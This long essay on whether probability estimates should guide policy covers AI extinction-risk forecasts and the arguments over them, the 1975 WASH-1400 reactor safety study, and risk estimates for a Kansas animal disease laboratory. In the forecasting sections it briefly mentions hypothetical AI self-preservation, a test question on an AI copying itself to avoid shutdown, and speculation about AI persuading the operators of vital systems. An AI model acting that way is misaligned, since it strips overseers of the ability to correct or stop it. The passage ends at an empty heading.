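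Events before 2030 will probably not settle much of the disagreement. One of the best test questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. By the institute's calculation, the answer can be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A later study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), found a similar pattern in arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which it broke down using language models. On existential risk, guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. They seldom differed about the current state of the technology, and values mattered more in debates about AI companions. Evidence should therefore settle the dispute over existential risk more easily than it would a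 clash of values, but much of that evidence will not be available for decades.

### Who used the figures, and who set them aside

The estimates known from the Senate forum of 2023 and the Capitol panel of 2026 came from individuals and from the researcher survey. A US federal assessment of catastrophic threats gave no probability for AI. The tournament's figures have had a clearer role in policy writing outside government. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the starting medians of the paired exercise. Lohn uses those medians to show how little agreement there is, and treats none of the figures as the best available estimate.

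*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the tournament more authority, treating its forecasts as "the gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe while warning that they are not necessarily correct. It uses them to assess whether faster science is worth the danger.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty for a global halt, includes a passage on expert opinion that cites percentages from the researcher survey and from individuals, including 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio. The passage does not include the tournament's lower number, less than half of 1 per cent from a group chosen for its forecasting record, although the results had been public for more than two years by then.

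Others gave reasons for discounting the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement noted that some of the most successful recent forecasters, including the team Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Metaculus put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9 per cent. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that people in these circles influence each other.

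There are also reasons to discount the experts' forecasts. About 42 per cent of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51 per cent of experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. That suspicion is speculative, but the dropout rate alone makes it risky to treat the 3 per cent estimate as the opinion of AI experts in general.

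Leaving out the lower estimate does more harm in some decisions than in others. Several sceptics in the paired exercise described even a 1 per cent risk as high. One saw no reason for policymakers to respond differently to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying than to a 25 per cent chance. A legislator could reasonably vote to fund safety research on either estimate, but has much more reason to ask which is right when deciding whether to halt AI development and give up its benefits.

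### How the forecasters have scored on AI

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters more so. Three of the four questions concerned standard tests of AI systems. Superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, while experts had given them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. The fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across the four questions, superforecasters averaged 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

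Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect faster change in their own fields, which would explain why they did better on AI but worse on climate. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

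Newer reviews broadly confirm the pattern on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. He also underestimated progress in his own forecasts, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

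Shorter-range forecasts have sometimes done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right on two of five tests and fairly close on two more. On the fifth, a test of hacking skills called Cybench, forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress support only a limited correction to their estimates of extinction risk. An AI catastrophe requires both very capable AI and a disaster that society fails to prevent, and the resolved questions test only forecasts of capability. The follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how much capability matters to the risk estimates. When superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose more than fourfold, but only to 1 per cent, a sixth of the experts' figure on the same assumption. In the paired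 exercise, the two sides nearly agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed 250-fold.

A larger correction is possible if AI arrives much sooner than 2070, since society would have less time to prepare. The sceptics' expectation that humans would remain the main force in the world until 2450 also looks harder to defend now that AI has moved faster than forecasters expected for several years. But this is an inference from the record, and the institute found no support for it in its own test. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks.

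The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and experts gave it 9 per cent.

Most forecasts may eventually come from machines. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. A legislator's office could soon get a forecast of that quality on almost any question within minutes. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less ordinary questions, including conditional ones ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). A question about extinction under a proposed law would be conditional and far outside the range of questions on which anyone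 has scored these systems.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore all of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object on political grounds to basing policy on forecasts of extinction, though not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that limits what people may do has to justify itself to those people, so if it acts on a probability, it must be able to explain where the probability came from. They consider three possible explanations and reject each one for AI.

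A forecaster can base an estimate on similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer has records of thousands of similar drivers, and its choice of records might change its estimate by 20 per cent, which is good enough. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

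Even plentiful data may not make an extinction estimate reliable. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths follows a regular pattern. Extending the trend line to the death of all humans gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking this result seriously, because a very slight downward curve in the line would make it a thousand times smaller.

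A forecaster can instead rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids. The estimate also would not show whether people could control such a system.

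Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but they use it as evidence against its estimates. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Participants used hardly any quantitative models in their written explanations. They speculated about AI persuading the operators of vital systems, or cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold.

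A good track record might still justify trusting someone who cannot explain a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction, and that no realistic record can show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, and so overstates a one in a million chance by a factor of 10,000. Their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even there the difference in score is tiny compared with ordinary luck. Identifying the better forecaster with 95 per cent confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

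This part of the argument works best for very small probabilities. A forecaster who gave 25 per cent to many events whose true chance was 0.1 per cent would soon look badly wrong, because if 25 per cent were right, there would be only a 0.3 per cent chance that none of 20 such events happened. So a track record could in principle discredit an estimate as high as the concerned group's, if there were 20 comparable events to forecast. The lack of such events is therefore the more serious problem.

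Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to forecast it. Scoring could add to the bias. Under Metaculus's rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose the higher end of the range.

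The last point is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent. The average is 0.505 per cent, about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one. Reporting that average gives the best expected score, and it is also the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, so the scoring rule does not distort the forecast.

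If forced to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, because earlier research had found that specialists forecast less well. The tournament's scores have since weakened that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the 0.38 per cent estimate will become fixed. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for guessing what others will say, and now that the medians are public, the easiest guess in a future tournament is the old median. The range of estimates could then narrow without any new evidence, much as the climate sensitivity range stayed in place while the science changed.

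In their view, policymakers turn the numbers back into vague feelings anyway. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. That is five times the tournament experts' median for extinction and about 40 times the superforecasters', though Khan may have meant a broader outcome than extinction.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

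Defenders of forecasting answer that stated probabilities make people accountable, whereas someone who calls an event "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Changes in a forecast can also be informative when the event has no obvious reference class. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

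This is a good defence of forecasting wars and AI milestones, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones. They would, for example, give weight to someone with a good record of forecasting AI's economic effects, if the questions were precise. The defence is weaker for forecasts of extinction, though a forecaster who expects it by 2100 could at least say what should happen by 2030 if that view is right. The paired exercise asked participants to do this, and their best answers were worth about one percentage point.

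Another reply, close to Grace's defence of her survey, is that avoiding numbers only hides the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk. They promise to argue for this elsewhere, but it is still a forecast, without a number, about the same unprecedented event.

A reader raised a related objection beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how anyone can be confident that restricting AI would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The reader wanted governments to check that their policies would also be good enough if the risk were high.

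Their best answer is that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. They acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but argue that those people have to justify their numbers, while people who would leave things alone do not. Much of the dispute is over whether to accept this principle. It is reasonable for a liberal state, and courts use something like it. It is less convincing when a mistake would harm everybody and could not be reversed, which is one argument for Bengio and Russell's proposal to put the burden on developers. The unreliability of forecasts does not settle who should bear the burden.

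Another comment on the essay resembles Russell's objection at the Senate forum that the risk depends on what people do about it. Scientists can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming no human response, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development.

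### Belief and plausibility

Lohn agrees that a single probability is a poor way to express opinions about AI catastrophe, but proposes asking experts for more numbers. He starts from the difference between randomness and ignorance. Someone rolling an ordinary die knows what is on its faces but not which will come up, whereas AI is like a die with mostly unknown faces.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you have to estimate how likely a star is on the next roll.

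- Only one side out of six certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Two sides certainly have no star. The other four might, so a star is possible to a degree of 4/6, or about 67 per cent. He calls this Plausibility.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star. If the hidden sides resemble them, the probability is 1/3, or about 33 per cent.

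The definitions come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. An expert divides 1 into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

Very different states of knowledge can therefore lead to the same probability. Lohn shows two of the many triplets that could produce the concerned group's 25 per cent.

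| | C | N | I | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with three hidden sides | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

For the first expert, the calculation is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. This person claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen. For the second, it is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25. This person has almost no evidence either way, and what little there is points three to one against catastrophe. A legislator who heard "25 per cent" from both would think they agreed. But the first expert would see little reason to fund more research, believing there is nothing left to find out, while the second would see an obvious need for it.

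Two people can also have the same Belief in catastrophe but very different probabilities. A sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1 per cent, and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has one of 25 per cent. They differ only in how much evidence they think they have against catastrophe. Lohn cannot say whether the participants in the paired exercise were like this, because nobody asked them.

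He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These questions take little time to ask, and the answers come close to the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to give. A senator with 30 seconds for each expert would probably learn more from those answers than from a p(doom).

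The arithmetic is weaker than the questions. The 25 per cent figure for the almost ignorant expert depends on assuming that the unknown would turn out in the same proportions as the little that is known. Splitting the unknown equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would instead give a probability of 49.9 per cent. Experts would also still be giving subjective numbers, and they have less practice with these than with probabilities. Lohn says policymakers should be as sceptical of these answers as of any others.

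The choice of method matters even more when an analyst combines estimates from several experts. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 per cent, because both experts add evidence for catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If the remainder represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 3 or 4 per cent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

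Plausibility could also gain more authority than it deserves. Lohn expects that high levels of ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action". The second expert in the table has a plausibility figure of 99.7 per cent, which means only that the expert has almost no evidence against a catastrophe. A headline could easily present it as near certainty of one.

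## The 1975 study of reactor accident probabilities

AI forecasters have no past catastrophes to count. American nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the early 1970s, because no large commercial reactor had melted down. But they did know how often pumps, valves and power supplies failed, and they combined thousands of such figures to estimate the probability that a reactor's core would melt. The US government praised the result in 1975 and disowned much of it in January 1979. Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to restore the method's reputation.

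### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a probability

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its 1957 report on reactor accidents, WASH-740, described a worst case with 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. The AEC thought such an accident extremely unlikely but had little except expert opinion to support this. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), some experts refused to give a probability because a number would imply that the probability could be calculated.

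An update in 1965 found that the worst accident might now kill 45,000 people, because newer reactors were larger. The AEC hoped to put this figure in context by estimating the probability of such an accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two failed attempts. In one, the AEC used the little operating experience available and could establish only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. At that rate, 1,000 reactors could have two a year. The other attempt produced a figure between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC did not publish the update.

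By 1971 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, was asking to see the update, and the Environmental Protection Agency was asking why the AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements. The AEC refused Gravel's request but promised a new study. It turned to calculation when a rival agency and hostile critics stopped accepting its judgement, as the Army Corps of Engineers did in Porter's history.

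Some people at the AEC were nervous about the study. In March 1972, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser, wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" He had reason to worry about false precision, since General Electric had put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency below 1 in 400 trillion, a figure he considered nonsense. James Ramey, one of the commissioners, was more afraid of the death tolls. He wanted convincing probabilities before anyone calculated consequences, and joked that he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life. The AEC's general manager, by contrast, hoped the study would bury WASH-740.

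The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. In May 1973 he won the commissioners over with a rough estimate of 1 in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The AEC approved the full study expecting a particular answer before he had done much of the detailed analysis.

### How event trees and fault trees work

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work that January, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. It took 60 people three years and examined two reactors, one of each main American type.

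The analysts began with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and then follows the safety systems in the order the plant needs them. At each system the tree splits into one branch for success and one for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence.

One of the study's sequences began with the loss of electricity from the grid, which happened about once in five years at a typical plant. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, so water must keep flowing. A backup system supplies the water, and the analysts gave it a 0.00015 chance of failing. If grid power returns within about an hour, the normal cooling system can take over. Past power cuts suggested a 0.2 chance that power would not return in time.

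| Backup water supply | Grid power back within an hour? | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Yes or no | 0.2 × 0.99985 = 0.19997 | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Yes | 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.8 = 0.000024 | Core stays cool |
| Fails | No | 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 | Core melts |

The last path comes to 6 core melts per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Andrew Ng's three-step chain to human extinction had the same form, but he had no failure records to put into it. Others have proposed using the full method for AI.

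Many of the study's numbers came from fault trees. Whole safety systems failed too rarely for anyone to count, so the analysts worked backwards from a system's failure to the parts that could cause it. Emergency equipment, for example, needs alternating current to run and direct current to switch it on. Losing either disables it, so the analysts added the two probabilities. If each is 0.001, the total is 0.002. The plant loses alternating current only if the grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so they multiplied those probabilities. They continued down the tree until they reached parts with a known failure rate.

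A few hundred reactor-years of experience were too little to estimate all those rates, so the analysts also used data from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants. The range for a single part typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to find the range for a whole system.

The trees also included human error. After a large pipe break, for example, operators had to realign the emergency cooling system while it was in use, and their errors accounted for much of its chance of failing. In some systems, mistakes in operation, testing or maintenance mattered more than faulty hardware.

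The hardest problem was that failures are often connected. The backup water supply in the example had a 0.00004 chance of failing when the grid was working. In a power cut, the chance rose to 0.00015 because some of the supply's pumps then depended on diesel generators, including one that two reactors shared. Using the lower figure would have understated the chance of the melt by a factor of almost four. An analyst who overlooks a shared cause can easily multiply several reasonable probabilities and get one that is far too small, as General Electric had probably done.

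### One in 20,000, and the meteorite

The sequences added up to a core-melt probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 50 times higher than the one in a million that many in the industry had believed. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study found that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. Its analysts combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population data in 140,000 ways, and the most likely result of a melt was less than one death.

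The study projected that the United States would have 100 reactors by about 1980. With that many, a chance of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year becomes 1 in 200 a year overall, or a 14 per cent chance of at least one core melt in 30 years. The study gave its uncertainty as a factor of five in either direction, so the 30-year chance could be anywhere from 3 to 53 per cent. A government might reasonably respond quite differently to the two ends of that range.

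People remembered the study's comparison with meteorites, which covered only accidents that killed 1,000 or more people. The executive summary estimated that 100 reactors would cause such an accident about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite striking an American population centre would kill that many. A core melt at any one of the 100 reactors was 5,000 times more likely.

The comparison also counted only people who died soon after the accident. By the study's own figures, an accident that caused about 170 extra cancers a year in the surrounding population, mostly over a few decades, was 100 times more likely than the one in the comparison. Leaving out delayed cancers favoured the reactors, because meteorites do not cause them on that scale.

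The summary also left out most of the uncertainty. Small notes under its graphs gave the factor of five, but the table that listed reactors beside meteorites, hurricanes and air crashes gave single figures. It put a frequency of air crashes, which came from counting, next to a reactor figure that came from a long chain of estimates. Ramey had added this kind of comparison to the plan, and Wellock attributes it partly to Ramey's interest in public relations.

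The NRC's press release called the study realistic and repeated the comparisons. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer told viewers that the study had found "a serious nuclear accident" about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. But the study had given a far higher probability to a meltdown that destroyed a reactor and killed nobody, which would surely also count as serious.

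The figures also reached Congress. The AEC had started the study partly to advise on extending the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. Morris Udall, a Democratic congressman from Arizona, complained on the same programme that people had used the study improperly to help pass the law. But Congress might well have extended the act without the study, since it had first passed the act in 1957, when it had WASH-740's death toll and no usable probability.

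### The Lewis report and the withdrawal

Critics attacked the study from the start. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged it at book length. NASA's move away from fault trees, which it had used in the 1960s, did not help the study's credibility. Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, asked the NRC for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, including both critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis.

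In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (September 1978) judged event trees and fault trees to be sound methods and recommended that the NRC use them more. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that these methods could ever show with much confidence that core melts were rarer than experience already showed.

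The group was more critical of the study's numbers. It could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. For example, the analysts had overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, but they had probably also underestimated failures with a shared cause, which made the risk look lower.

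The group's worst example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the three failed independently, all would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If a shared fault disabled all three in 1 per cent of the cases where one failed, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. The analysts multiplied these two bounds and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, 500 times as much. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They also criticised NRC staff for defending the calculation long after its faults were plain.

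Defenders of the study disputed how much it had understated its uncertainty. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, a 1981 paper in a nuclear engineering journal, cites an industry finding that the error ranges were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much. Another industry review, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but even so judged the error ranges too small by a factor of 13.

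On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a decision, but they could still use them to compare one design with another. Anyone who asked for the study would receive the Lewis report with it.

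Each side interpreted the NRC's action in its own favor. Henry Kendall, a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the NRC had demolished the industry's claim to have proved reactors safe. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, said that the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement and would use the study's techniques more effectively. Lewis and Udall were more careful, both saying that reactors might be no less safe than people had thought, but that the government knew less about their safety than it had claimed.

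NRC staff found it hard to keep the study's method separate from its total risk estimate. Tom Murley, who had helped to set up the study and later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission had told its staff to use the method carefully, but for a while they seem to have been reluctant to use it at all.

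### What Three Mile Island confirmed

On 28 March 1979 a pump failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island. A maintenance error had disabled the backup water supply. A relief valve opened to release pressure, as it should, but then stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Operators misunderstood the situation and turned off pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

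The accident fitted the study's broad findings well. Before 1975, designers concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe. The study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained six months before the accident that the NRC was giving these too little attention. The study also found that a core melt need not cause a disaster outside the plant.

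The study did not predict the exact sequence of events at Three Mile Island. It had not examined a reactor of that design, and Bartel notes that its trees contained no path in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed.

The accident could not confirm the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, because a single melt cannot establish a rate that low. If anything, it suggested a higher rate. NRC staff had counted 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience with this broad type of reactor. The chance of a melt in that time was only about 3 per cent under the study's estimate, and about 15 per cent at the top of its stated range, one in 4,000. Neither probability is low enough to refute the study. The accident therefore restored the study's reputation even though it was slight evidence against its best-known number.

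Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing the method as important for licensing, new designs and research priorities. Nobody had corrected the 1975 estimate by then, but people had found the study more useful as a list of weaknesses in reactors.

### Why a ranking can survive a bad total

For the first of its two reactors, the study estimated about 20 core melts per million reactor-years from small leaks and 3 from large pipe breaks. If every failure rate behind these figures was too low, and both results were therefore ten times too low, small leaks would still cause almost seven times as many melts as large breaks, and an inspector would still know to check for them first. But the yearly chance of a melt among 100 reactors would be about 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 200, which might change a government's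 mind about building them.

A fix can be worth making even if nobody trusts the estimate of the total probability. In the same reactor, two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of pipes that could not withstand it. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice, and if the other then failed, the core could start to melt and radioactivity would have a direct route out. The study calculated that testing the valves monthly would make this about 20 times less likely. Testing was sensible whether the original probability was 4 in a million, as the study estimated, or 40 in a million. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors that had it.

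Regulators can also use the trees to judge how serious a fault is once they find it. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had attacked the 1975 estimate, gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for some time.

Rankings can also be wrong if errors affect some items much more than others. A shared cause that the analysts missed may have this effect, and a danger missing from the trees is not ranked at all. The study estimated that earthquakes would cause a core melt only about once in 10 million reactor-years, and it expected floods and tidal waves to add little. Lewis and his colleagues were not convinced that earthquakes and fires were negligible.

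### Safety goals and Fukushima

Estimates of overall risk later returned to official use. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. Checking whether a plant meets these goals requires an estimate of its overall risk, the kind of figure the NRC had called unreliable in 1979.

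The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took more care over the next set of estimates. NUREG-1150, a new study of five plants, used 15 more years of data. The commission had outsiders review the 1989 draft because the study's credibility would be so important to the agency's policy on severe accidents. The final version in 1990 gave results similar to those of the 1975 study, though somewhat more reassuring.

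In 1995 the NRC decided to use risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the data allowed, but to keep its older safety rules as well. Those rules require several independent layers of protection, however unlikely an accident appears. Under this approach, called risk-informed regulation, an estimated probability can influence a decision but can't determine it alone. Guidance from 1998 lets a plant's owner use a risk calculation to support a request to change the plant's licence. The decision then depends heavily on how much the change would raise the chance of core damage, which is usually easier to estimate than the total chance.

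In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted. The accident again matched the study's list of dangers better than its probabilities. The study had identified the loss of all outside and emergency power as an important route to a melt. At Fukushima the earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami it caused then flooded the emergency generators. An analyst who treated those two failures as independent and multiplied their probabilities would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing all power.

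The disaster also let critics compare the calculations with a simple count of melted cores. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima had five between them in roughly 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year. That is about seven times the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 and outside its stated range. But the count mixes very different designs and treats Fukushima's three meltdowns, which had a single cause, as separate events. Counting accidents instead of cores gives about 1 in 4,800, which is just inside the range. The record therefore suggests that the 1975 estimate was too optimistic for the world's reactors as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about any one plant.

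Confidence in very low estimates for floods and earthquakes fell most. In 2012 the NRC ordered every operating American plant to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment to keep its fuel cool if an extreme natural event cut off all its normal power. The order included plants whose owners had calculated that such an event was extremely unlikely.

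## Two release estimates for one animal disease laboratory

Work by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) led to two very different risk estimates, less than two years apart, for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, an animal disease laboratory planned for Kansas. In 2010 the chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and infect animals outside within 50 years appeared to be about 70 per cent. In 2012 the official estimate of the chance of any accidental release was 0.11 per cent.

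### Why Congress held back the construction money

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals, and an outbreak can shut a country out of the international livestock trade. The United States has been free of it since 1929, and since 1937 the law has barred research on the live virus on the mainland unless the government makes an exception. From 1954, scientists studied such diseases on Plum Island, which is nearly two miles off Long Island and has no livestock outside the laboratory.

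In January 2009 DHS decided to replace the ageing Plum Island centre with a laboratory on a university campus in Manhattan, Kansas. About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the site. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how DHS had modelled the spread of escaped virus and said DHS had left out an outbreak's effect on the domestic market.

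Congress responded in the next budget law by barring DHS from spending construction money until the department had assessed the risk at the Kansas site and the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the assessment. The law did not set a maximum acceptable risk.

The review went to a committee of the National Research Council, the academy's operating arm. According to the National Academies, DHS first planned to study little more than airborne virus. The committee persuaded it to include waste and contaminated objects such as clothing, because recent laboratory escapes had happened in those ways. Contaminated objects were one of the two largest sources of risk in the assessment.

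### How 70 per cent emerged

DHS described the risk from the laboratory as "extremely low" compared with the risk that foot-and-mouth disease would enter the country some other way, and did not announce a 70 per cent risk. The committee rejected this comparison because DHS had never estimated the risk of the disease entering by other routes.

The committee then used DHS's own estimates to assess the risk over the laboratory's expected life. According to the National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, a chapter of the 2010 review, the chance of a release that caused infection outside the laboratory was nearly 70 per cent over 50 years, with economic damage of $9 billion to $50 billion. If the risk is the same every year, that chance is about 2.4 per cent a year. DHS had divided the risk among several escape routes and never calculated the total.

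The 70 per cent figure was the best-known number in the dispute, but neither DHS nor the committee had endorsed it. The committee wrote that the figure followed if DHS's inputs were credible, and it doubted that they were. For example, DHS had ignored the daily washing of animal pens, which would throw large amounts of virus into the air. The committee thought the true risk could well be higher.

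### What the two figures measure

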